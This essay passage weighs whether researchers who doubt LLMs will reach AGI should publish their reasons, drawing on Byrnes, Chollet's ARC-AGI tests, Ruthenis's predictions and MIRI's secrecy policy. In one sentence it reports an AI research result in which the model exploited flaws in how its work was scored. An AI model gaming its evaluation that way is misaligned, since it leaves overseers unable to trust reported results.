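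The reader who complained in June 2026 about not knowing which systems Byrnes meant was thinking of this change. The reader guessed that reinforcement learning took about 20 per cent of the computing used to train current models, and imagined it later taking 80 or 95 per cent, with a great variety of practice environments. The reader thought this was obviously how LLMs would become AGI if they ever did, so it hardly mattered whether they could do so in their original form.

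Byrnes replied that RLVR was now "thoroughly baked into the definition" of an LLM. He said that anyone who thinks the right kind and amount of RLVR will produce an LLM that can take over the world disagrees with him. This made his claim easier to refute, because he can't dismiss a future success by crediting it to reinforcement learning. His reply also fits the broad definition he gave in 2025. But he clarified this only after a reader asked, and the original post is too old to mention RLVR.

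Other cases remain unclear. In the comments on the continual learning post, one person asked about an LLM whose first layer could take the last layer's output for the previous token as input. Another pointed to a Sakana AI system in which a second network takes in a document and immediately generates a small set of extra weights for the LLM. A third suggested treating successive versions of a model as one learner, since developers train each version partly on what went wrong with the last. Byrnes called the Sakana work cool, but said it wasn't "real" continual learning as he had defined it in the post. Someone also asked whether his argument was about post-trained LLMs or only pre-trained ones. He admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between different claims.

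If one of these designs became AGI, some people would call it the LLM that proved Byrnes wrong, and others would call it the new paradigm he predicted. If he had published what he thinks LLMs lack, people could already check whether the design has it, and they wouldn't have to argue later about whether it counts as an LLM.

### Waiting for the outcome

In 2023 Byrnes wrote that we would find out "soon enough" whether LLMs were a dead end, and in 2025 "quite soon". He gave a similar answer when a reader asked why, as he claimed, a closed system of LLMs could never come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. The reader mentioned a system, published two days earlier, that seemed to work in much the way human mathematics advances. Byrnes replied that this system used a program to check its proofs, whereas human mathematicians had long managed without one. He then left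 the argument with "Time will tell!"

But people learn slowly by waiting. Suppose a listener gives the dead-end claim a 50 per cent chance, and thinks that if LLMs can become AGI, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that they will. After a year without AGI he should be at 53 per cent, and after five years at 63. The unexplained statement in the earlier worked example moved him further, to 67 per cent, in an afternoon. A funder waiting for the answer would have had to spend five years' budget without it.

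A clear answer would come even later, once AGI exists. Byrnes is wrong if an LLM becomes AGI first and right if another kind of AI does, but in the second case he expects almost no warning. He thinks the crucial algorithms will look like a minor research topic until shortly before superintelligence. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could take the new kind of AI from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. He therefore wants researchers to work out how to make it safe before it looks relevant. If he is right about the lack of warning, the answer will come too late for the decisions that depend on it.

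The outcome also won't show who had good reasons. In the worked example, a researcher would call LLMs a dead end for a sound reason 20 per cent of the time if the claim was true, and for an unsound one 10 per cent of the time. So if LLMs turn out to be a dead end, a third of the researchers who said so without explanation will have been right by luck. People will turn to the researchers who were right for advice about what comes next, but someone who doubted LLMs because they miscalculated how much text was left to train on may know nothing about brain-like AI.

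### If an LLM invents its successor

If LLM agents did most of the research behind a brain-like algorithm that became AGI, people who bet on LLMs would say that LLMs had led to AGI. Byrnes could say that no LLM had become AGI, and his claim that LLMs are a dead end would be literally true.

Whether LLMs or human researchers invent brain-like AI matters little to Byrnes's work on safety, because a ruthless one is equally dangerous either way. He accepts that it matters more for timelines. A civil servant who wants to know how long there is to prepare needs to know whether LLMs can invent it. If so, the date depends on how fast companies improve them, and otherwise mostly on when human researchers have the right ideas.

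One participant in the June 2026 discussion agreed with Byrnes that the LLMs of 2026 are only research tools, but saw a "smooth-ish path in design space" from them to dangerous AGI, which companies might follow over several years. If each model differs only slightly from the one before, people may never agree on which was the last LLM. The two sides could avoid some of this disagreement by making two bets now, one on whether an LLM will become AGI and one on whether LLMs will do most of the work of inventing AGI.

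### The word "plateau"

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Byrnes assumed that LLMs were so far ahead of other approaches that they would either plateau soon or be the first to transform the world. That came close to setting a deadline for the plateau. He withdrew the word "plateau" in June 2026, and now says only that LLMs "might (or might not)" keep getting better at some things, but will always be bad at others that matter.

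There is a good case that he was only clarifying what he had meant. His reasons were mainly theoretical even in 2023, and a model can lack one ability and still improve rapidly at others. He left the old text in place, blamed his own "sloppy thinking", and pointed out the change in a separate post.

The change also made his claim harder to refute. LLMs did not plateau soon after April 2023, so anyone who took the footnote literally could have cited three years of rapid progress as evidence against him. Under the new wording, neither rapid progress nor a slowdown counts against him unless it involves the "other things", which he doesn't list. I think he was sincere, but his original prediction had begun to look wrong, and nobody else can check the new one.

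If Byrnes had published a list of those abilities in 2023, readers could now check whether he has dropped any that LLMs have since learned. He did mention flexible hierarchical planning, and LLM agents that complete eight-hour programming tasks must do some planning. He may have underrated LLMs here, or he may have meant a kind of planning that the agents still can't do.

### What people can still test

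Byrnes has made several public claims that people could test without knowing his private reasons.

| Claim | What would count against it | What makes it hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new AI paradigm | LLM agents invent one with little human help | People have to agree on what counts as a new paradigm |
| An LLM that has never seen linear algebra can't learn it from textbooks in its context window | It correctly answers hard questions that go beyond the books | Somebody has to train a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text |
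| A closed system of LLMs can't get useful new concepts into its own weights | Later versions use a concept that was not in the original data | People have to agree on what counts as a new concept |
| No LLM will found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year on its own | One does | The answer would probably come too late to help |

The claim about research is the most useful for forecasting. Byrnes made it in the June 2026 discussion and added that LLMs would not massively multiply the quantity or quality of the intellectual work. Because he said "always", a single clear counterexample would refute the claim about research. An example would be if people supplied the goal and the computing power, LLM agents came up with a way of learning that isn't a refinement of LLMs, and other researchers adopted it because it could do something LLMs can't.

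Researchers could try a version of this test without waiting for a new paradigm. They could train an LLM only on text from before 2017 and see whether agents built on it came up with something like the transformer. A failure wouldn't prove much, since it took a whole field of researchers years to develop it, and the older text might not be enough to train a capable model. A success would be strong evidence against Byrnes if he had agreed beforehand that the transformer was a big enough step. He might not agree, because he thinks the next paradigm will probably abandon deep neural networks.

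In the newest evidence on AI doing AI research, METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled and attributed this mostly to AI. This counts somewhat against Byrnes's comparison of LLMs with ordinary programming tools. The comparison already looked doubtful in 2025, when he asked his followers on X whether LLMs or integrated development environments, the standard software for writing code, had done more for programming. Most chose LLMs, though a substantial minority disagreed. He noted that future LLMs would be better, and that some of his followers might not be skilled at using them.

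METR's finding is much weaker evidence about who will invent a new paradigm, because Anthropic's researchers are improving LLMs. AI can also double a company's speed by writing code and running experiments while people still come up with the important ideas. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how much of the thinking the AI did.

The finding could still affect Byrnes's timeline. He says his estimate of 5 to 25 years more or less assumes business as usual. If LLMs also doubled the speed of the researchers who are looking for a new paradigm, the same work would take 2.5 to 12.5 years. METR studied only one company, so nobody knows whether the speed-up extends to those researchers.

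Mathematics offers another possible test of Byrnes's view. He has argued that a program can build a great deal of new knowledge by itself, as AlphaZero did when it overtook centuries of human chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours, but he doesn't think LLMs are doing anything like this. When one produced a result on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, mathematicians could understand it quickly using concepts they already had or could find in a textbook. By contrast, a teenager who has just started number theory needs years of study to follow the most advanced work in the field. A proof that experts could follow only after months of learning concepts an LLM had invented would count heavily against him. He believed that for some other results, the companies had not released the model's reasoning and mathematicians were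 still puzzled about how it had found the answer.

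## What happened to doubts about language models that were argued in public

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, has argued for years that LLMs won't become AGI just by getting bigger. Unlike Byrnes, he has published his reasons, a way to test them, and a sketch of what he would build instead. He thinks LLMs mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from their training data, so they do well on problems that resemble the data and badly on new ones. In his view, a larger model has more patterns but is not much better at handling unfamiliar problems. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the field's focus on ever-larger models has blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence.

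He would rather build a system that assembles solutions from a library of reusable ideas and adds new ideas to the library as it solves more problems. The Decoder reports that he set up a lab, Ndea, to do this.

### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Chollet published the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers helps little. Chollet said even children could solve the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests and offers prize money to people who beat them. It released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

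ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later and uses simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover the goal as well as the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every frontier model scored below 1 per cent. The score depends on how many moves a player needs:

score for a level = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

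At launch, the human move count came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 moves and the AI needed 100, the AI scored 1 per cent for the level. An AI that finished every level but always took 26 per cent more moves than the human would score 63 per cent overall. A middling score can therefore mean that a model finishes the games but is slow to work them out.

### The scores, and the software around the model

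| Test | Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | Within a $10,000 limit on computing |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 87.5% | 172 times as much computing |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | No custom software |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard harness |
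| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI models for about a year. In 2025, models such as GPT-4.5 were far behind people on tests of this kind, but by April 2026 frontier models were easily passing the existing benchmarks, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

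The last two rows of the table show the same model in different harnesses (another word for scaffolding), so the difference between them isn't progress over time. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The change of harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

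The most widely spread figures were 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that they came from different harnesses, and admitted that its own launch coverage had also made the mistake of comparing them directly. Astra still made a large advance when the models are compared in the same harness. In the Standard harness, it raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. In the other, where Astra scored 99.9 per cent, Sol would have scored around 30 per cent, according to an OpenAI estimate quoted by a commenter in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*.

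The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That is reasonable, because an AGI shouldn't need a special arrangement for its memory. But the people who took the test could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter harness arguably gives a model conditions closer to theirs. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

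### How Chollet changed his mind

In June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet several times why the best LLM wouldn't master his test within a year. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, a forum summary of the interview, records that Chollet doubted whether approaches driven by LLMs and scaling could do it, and thought they had reached a plateau. But he also said the question was empirical.

Six months later, o3 did it. OpenAI had trained this LLM with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Chollet called its ability to adapt to new tasks unprecedented in the GPT family and wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

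Chollet kept part of his argument. He opens the abstract of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), by saying that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This claim is narrower than his 2024 doubt about LLM-driven approaches, because it leaves room for other kinds of training to succeed. Anyone can compare the two statements to see what he gave up because of o3.

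When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that rapid gains on it would be real progress towards AGI. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the benchmark less than six months after its release. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet then said that progress was "twice as fast" as he had predicted, and brought forward his AGI forecast.

Chollet still doesn't think Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the moment AGI was created. ARC Prize, whose post Chollet reviewed before publication, declined to make that claim. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the foundation now wants to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI can improve itself.

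Critics can call this moving the goalposts, and with ARC-AGI-1 they have a point. The test's promoters had said that solving it was on the critical path to AGI. After o3, Chollet called it the most basic possible assessment of fluid intelligence, so passing it meant rather little, even though failing it meant a great deal. With ARC-AGI-3, though, the foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also reported that it had been wrong to expect AIs to go on needing far more moves than people even when they solved a game. It found that once a frontier model understands the rules, it plays about as efficiently as a person.

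### Ruthenis's predictions of March 2025

Thane Ruthenis kept his thoughts about scaffolded LLMs to himself in 2023, but later set out his doubts at length in *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), which predicts that no known way of improving LLMs will lead to AGI. In the comments, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that somebody would use LLMs to build something that could take off anyway. His predictions have had mixed results so far.

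Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and expected later models to continue the pattern, with "meaningless benchmark jumps" but nothing paradigm-shifting. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and at that point the forecast looked roughly right. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that the year had brought no very large jumps, although METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024.

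GPT-6 Astra fits his prediction much less well, since ARC Prize considers it a step change. But by GPT-6 he meant a model with roughly 10,000 times the scale, which he thought OpenAI might train by 2029. He had noticed that the company was already using its version numbers for other things. His prediction was wrong if the name is what counts, but it can't yet be tested on a model of the size he meant. A high score alone could not have refuted him, because he had dismissed benchmark jumps in advance.

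He predicted that reinforcement learning would make LLMs reliable at fixed tasks, but that they would "fall flat on their faces" elsewhere and not generalise much beyond subjects where answers are easy to check. Astra's performance in unfamiliar games is strong evidence against the prediction that they would fail outside fixed tasks. It is weaker evidence against the prediction about subjects where answers are hard to check, because a game has a clear win condition.

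**Mathematics.** Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025, though he thought it might take years. In September 2026, OpenAI's revised launch post for Astra listed a FrontierMath score of 83 per cent for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web. That score supports his guess that AI would beat the test, but doesn't show whether it did so by the end of 2025. He also said that if AI "solved" mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. That hasn't happened, but he didn't say how much of mathematics AI would have to solve.

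**Agents.** He wrote that LLMs were still as bad as GPT-3.5 at staying on course through a long, complicated task, and that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough. That description is out of date, because agents now complete programming tasks that take people a working day or more. His suspicion that benchmark results were impressive because the tasks were tidier than real work has held up better. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the usual extrapolations give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times those Google sees.

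He thought hype might lead companies to make mass layoffs, and that the companies that did would fail. He gave no date or number of layoffs, so little of this prediction can be checked.

Ruthenis expected LLMs to be useful tools by the 2030s, but not broadly capable agents. He guessed that someone would find a different approach within 5 to 15 years, and thought it pretty likely that people had until 2030. Many forecasters have since moved the other way. Zvi puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. These are still forecasts, so they don't refute Ruthenis.

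He also predicted that the probability he gave to other views would "evaporate" by the end of 2025. That September, in a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), he wrote that he was surer than ever that LLMs wouldn't scale to AGI. But he still gave about a 20 per cent chance that they would become transformative or cause a catastrophe, so the probability he gave to other views had not evaporated.

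Some readers of the original post also recorded their views. One agreed with the overall picture at roughly 60 per cent, "for the sake of later evaluation", and another at about 70. Somebody else asked Ruthenis to attach a probability to each claim. He hadn't, so most of his predictions can be marked right or wrong only loosely, and nobody can score his calibration.

### The argument from original insight

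Cole Wyeth and others argue that LLMs don't produce original insights. Ruthenis adapted a picture from Wyeth that helps explain why they might not. In this picture, an LLM's abilities are scattered, separate points, each a problem whose solution was in the training data, plus the area immediately around each point. If this is right, an LLM can look brilliant at one task and fail at a very similar one, and it will rarely reach an idea far from anything people have written.

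The picture is hard to refute from outside, because nobody knows everything in the training data. Ruthenis was also suspicious of reports that AIs had made discoveries, and he examined three in *A Bear Case*. In one, most of the improvement came from the model exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. In another, scientists chose a problem they knew was ready to be solved, then picked the right hypothesis from several the AI had suggested. In the third, the AI produced research plans with steps such as inventing a theory of everything. In his view, people supply the judgement in such cases and then credit the model with it.

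That explanation doesn't work for some of the mathematics of 2026. FrontierMath Erdős, a new benchmark, consists of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of them, at a cost of up to 300 dollars per attempt, and that no other model solved any. One solution disproved a conjecture with a counterexample. Both proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to interpret Astra's answers generously or pick out the good ones.

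LLMs have now had some original insights, if that means correct answers that nobody had found before. But additional runs costing more than $220,000 raised the total number of solved problems only to five. Astra made 172 further attempts at most of the other problems and solved none. Mathematicians had also already posed the problems, which is part of doing mathematics.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had anticipated this dispute in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), published shortly before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that generating new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier he could think of that LLMs might not cross, but that it was very hard to define because what people call new is usually an old idea applied to a different problem. A sceptic can describe Astra's proofs that way, but could say the same of most published mathematics.

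The Erdős results refute the claim that LLMs can't discover anything, but two narrower doubts are still defensible. Ruthenis doubted in 2025 that faster checking of conjectures would lead to paradigm shifts even in mathematics, and a handful of solved problems isn't a paradigm shift. Byrnes would be impressed by proofs that rest on new concepts.

### What critics could do with a published reason

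Carlini asked sceptics to name in advance a line that they thought LLMs couldn't cross, and to admit they were wrong if LLMs crossed it. He had done roughly this himself. In 2021 he believed that a system trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs or form an internal model of the world, and he later said plainly that he had been wrong. He also suggested other lines, and noted that LLMs were already crossing some of them. For instance, researchers had trained an LLM on chess games between weak players and it played better than any of those players, although people had said that an LLM could never do better than its training data.

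Ruthenis named some conditions under which he would change his mind, and readers immediately argued about them. One complained that his list amounted to saying he would change his mind once LLMs were AGI. Another defended him by arguing that tests once thought to require general intelligence, such as chess, had turned out not to, so the remaining tests were bound to be close to AGI itself. The defender accepted that, as a result, nobody may be able to tell AGI is imminent until the last moment.

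Another reader worked out with Ruthenis exactly where they differed, so anyone who reads their exchange knows which measurements to watch. Both thought the key ability was staying on course through long tasks of any kind. The reader believed that LLMs had been getting better at this and would keep improving if trained in many different environments. Ruthenis expected each round of training to extend the models' range a little, at a steeply growing cost, without the models ever learning the general skill.

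A fellow sceptic replied that his reasons were subtly different. He thought LLMs struggled with tasks involving a lot of unusual, interconnected knowledge that wasn't on the internet, and said he wouldn't be too surprised to see them handle some long tasks. A survey would have counted the two as having the same opinion, but if LLMs improve at long tasks, that is evidence against Ruthenis's view and much weaker evidence against the other sceptic's.

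Sometimes a published argument also changed its author's mind a little. In 2025, a sceptic with a view close to Ruthenis's argued that LLMs would not hit a wall, but that their developers would run out of money and computing power before the models became dangerous. Others replied with estimates of how long the growth could last. He calculated that after seven more years of growth, LLMs could do tasks that take a person over a year, and admitted that this made him "a bit more concerned".

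### Whether ARC-AGI helped companies fix the weakness

ARC-AGI is a good place to look for the harm that silent sceptics fear, because Chollet told the field what he thought was missing and the foundation offered money to anyone who could supply it. Models mastered the first test in about five years, the second in about one year and the third in less than six months.

Companies did target the tests. OpenAI trained o3 on the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. With a harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. The foundation behind the tests expected the best ideas from such harnesses to be built into models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique.

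It's much less clear that this sped up progress towards general intelligence. A company can tune a system to a test without giving it the ability the test is supposed to measure. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness made by hand for one of the games, it scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Astra's result is more impressive because it came from games the foundation doesn't publish, but OpenAI could still have practised on many similar ones.

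Astra's other scores are inconclusive. Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index, ranked it clearly first. Artificial Analysis, which uses a different selection, initially gave it 61 points, the same as Sol. It found that Astra had improved at some kinds of work and declined at others, including reasoning over long documents. If Astra had become generally more intelligent, it should have gained on both indexes. Its tie with Sol is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had concentrated on abilities like those in ARC-AGI, though it could also reflect Artificial Analysis's choice of tests. An expert quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI.

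Companies also had their own reasons to improve reasoning and agents, since customers pay for both. OpenAI would probably have trained models to reason at length even without Chollet's puzzles, because the same method helps with mathematics and programming. How much he sped up progress is unknown, because nobody has compared the weaknesses he publicised with similar ones that went unpublicised.

Chollet also published a sketch of a solution, and Astra's play looks a little like it. He had long said that an intelligent system should build solutions out of reusable pieces. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation that it made up as it played. When ARC Prize let it run code in another harness, it wrote a set of small programs for each game, including a maze solver that it extended to handle combat and moving guards. But nothing public shows that OpenAI got the idea from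 Chollet, and programmers have always worked this way, so an LLM could have learned it from their code.

The companies therefore had a public target, prize money and a rough suggestion about what to build, and the effects of the three are hard to separate. The target and the money probably made some work happen sooner. There is little sign that the suggestion did, which matters because it is the closest of the three to what Byrnes withholds.

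Chollet's goal also differs from Byrnes's. In 2024 Chollet complained that OpenAI had delayed AGI by leading other companies to stop sharing their research and by drawing the whole field into LLMs. If his tests sent researchers towards the missing ability sooner, he would consider that a success.

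## Whether the danger justifies silence, and what can be disclosed safely

In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes explains why he keeps quiet about what he thinks LLMs lack. He reasons that if his ideas are "wrong and stupid", it's just as well that he doesn't spread them, and if they are right, spreading them would mostly do more harm than good.

If Byrnes's idea is wrong, keeping it private stops it from misleading the public, but he still believes it and plans his work around it. If LLMs become AGI, much of his research on brain-like AI may be about the wrong systems, and a critic who had found the mistake in 2023 could have saved him years. He doesn't need to be right about everything for the research to be useful, though. It concerns AI that plans with a model of the world and learns from rewards, and he thinks people could build such a system with or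 without deep neural networks.

Other people make choices based on Byrnes's view too. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Someone who leaves that majority to work on brain-like AI, partly because they trust Byrnes, would want to know if he had made a mistake. And if he is right, nearly the whole field is preparing for the wrong kind of AI, so sharing his reasons could do a lot of good.

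### When publishing beats silence

A sceptic who is deciding whether to publish a reason has four things to estimate: the chance that the reason is right (p), the harm of publishing it if it is right (h), the benefit of publishing it if it is right (b), and the value of having it corrected if it is wrong (c). If silence scores zero, publishing is better when

(1 − p)c + pb > ph

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 10, b is 2 and c is 4. Publishing is then better if p is below one-third. A sceptic who thinks her reason has a 20 per cent chance of being right gains 1.6 on average by publishing, while one who thinks hers has a 50 per cent chance loses 2.

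Byrnes's footnote in effect sets c, the value of correction, to zero. Publishing is then a mistake whenever h is larger than b, however likely the idea is to be right. If correction is worth something, the decision depends on the sceptic's confidence.

She has only her own estimate of p, and the best way to find out whether it is too high is to show the reason to critics, but if her estimate is high she will decide not to. Suppose she puts p at 60 per cent when a well-informed outsider would put it at 20. Publishing would be worth 1.6 by the outsider's estimate but would lose 3.2 by hers, so she says nothing and her estimate stays at 60 per cent. Sceptics who doubt their own ideas publish them and get corrected, so the ideas that escape criticism are the ones their owners feel surest about, in some cases only because nobody has criticised them.

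The opposite mistake is worse with these numbers. A sceptic who thinks p is 20 per cent when it is 60 will publish and lose 3.2. Someone who doesn't know whether she is overconfident or underconfident therefore has some reason to lean towards silence.

She also has to use the right p, which is the chance that she knows what LLMs lack. That may be much lower than the chance that they lack something. A researcher could be 95 per cent sure that LLMs are a dead end and only 30 per cent sure that her explanation is right, in which case she should publish her explanation. Byrnes said "never" about LLMs but was much more modest about his "grand ideas" in the footnote.

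Other numbers give very different answers.

| Situation | h | b | c | Publish if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Critics would catch only half the mistakes | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Somebody else will soon publish the idea anyway | 5 | 2 | 4 | 57% |
| A right reason would redirect many safety researchers | 10 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| The idea is the main thing holding AGI back | 100 | 2 | 4 | 4% |

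### Whether one person's idea would speed anything up

The last row shows how much depends on h. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives reasons to think h is small. He argues that while LLMs keep improving with scale, companies don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. On this view, companies would ignore Byrnes's idea until scaling stopped working, and then it would be one more proposal among many.

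Alexander also estimates how long a new paradigm might take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the median is sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance of five or less. He thinks the real waits will be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI will increasingly help them. With so many people looking, one person's silence probably won't delay the next advance much.

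But his argument about a short stall assumes that one of the existing proposals works. Byrnes points out that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to find out how the cortex learns, and have failed. He adds that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, arrived later than they could have. He also says he doesn't know why nobody has won the long-standing million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If none of the existing proposals works, companies could try them all and still be stuck, and a correct hint might save them years.

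An incomplete hint might be enough for researchers to work out the rest. Byrnes expects that once they understand in outline how the brain figures things out, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them with the details. He expects the final stretch to superintelligence to take at most 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs get there, has it taking millions. If he is right, AGI will follow soon after the idea, and anyone who brings the idea forward by a month will bring AGI forward by nearly a month.

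One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* noted that several published alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without substantially beating it. If that is typical, most published ideas about architecture change very little. Another reader replied that all these designs may share a limitation of the whole approach, which is roughly what Byrnes believes.

A third estimated that a training run using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about 200,000 dollars in 2025 and would cost about 30,000 in 2030. Falling prices make a correct idea more dangerous to publish, because more people can afford to try it. They also make it more likely that somebody else will find the idea soon, so publishing it would do less to change when AGI arrives.

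Byrnes claimed only that his ideas might bring AGI "marginally sooner", but even a small change can matter if the stakes are as high as he thinks. Suppose publishing brings AGI forward by one month, and each extra year of preparation would cut the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. Publishing then adds about 0.08 points to the risk, an expected loss of nearly seven million lives in a population of eight billion. But if his reasons persuaded enough safety researchers to study brain-like AI that the risk fell by 0.1 points, publishing would save lives overall, though nobody knows the size of either effect to within a factor of ten.

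Publicly claiming that LLMs cannot reach AGI may do some harm even if the reasons stay private. Byrnes complains that researchers who are trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful present themselves as allies of people who want to stop AI, since neither group likes LLMs. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this kind of work describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". Anyone who persuades the public that LLMs are a dead end may therefore send money and talent to these researchers, even without giving them a technical hint. Byrnes runs that risk by stating his conclusion, even though he keeps the mechanism private.

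One safety researcher has described a rule for deciding what to withhold. If an idea is right, people will have to discover it on the way to AGI, so the researcher can safely keep thinking about it in private until somebody else publishes it, and then discuss it freely. Waiting does little harm if there is plenty of time between the discovery and AGI. If that time is as short as Byrnes expects, safety researchers who first hear of the idea when it is published would have to rush their work.

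### What happened when MIRI stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AGI safety, tried silence on a larger scale. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its new results private unless somebody made a specific case for releasing them. Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) explains why.

MIRI was looking for a new way to build AI, one that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares compared what it might find to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower limit for each result, so users know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could safely have told everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop the programs that do. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which its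 discoveries would resemble, because it can take five or ten years to see what an insight leads to.

Soares also hoped secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. They had been shying away from promising ideas because it took so much effort to work out whether each one was safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, they could develop an idea before considering its dangers.

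He expected that under this policy MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, get less criticism from outside, and do less to help people elsewhere. He called these drawbacks substantial but predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause, and he still had some hope for the theory. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its ambitions for this kind of research after reviewing its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

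The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because most ambitious research fails and nobody ran the same project in the open for comparison. But it is a good example of how a private p can be too high. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. Outside critics might have been less hopeful, and might have helped work out which of his three explanations was correct, which they still can't do. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls MIRI's secrecy understandable but complains that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed, or why.

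*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes withholding within a research team. Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022, was on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to ideas that could make AI more capable. He thought that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Kwa wasn't sure that knowing more would have made the project succeed, but thought it would have helped.

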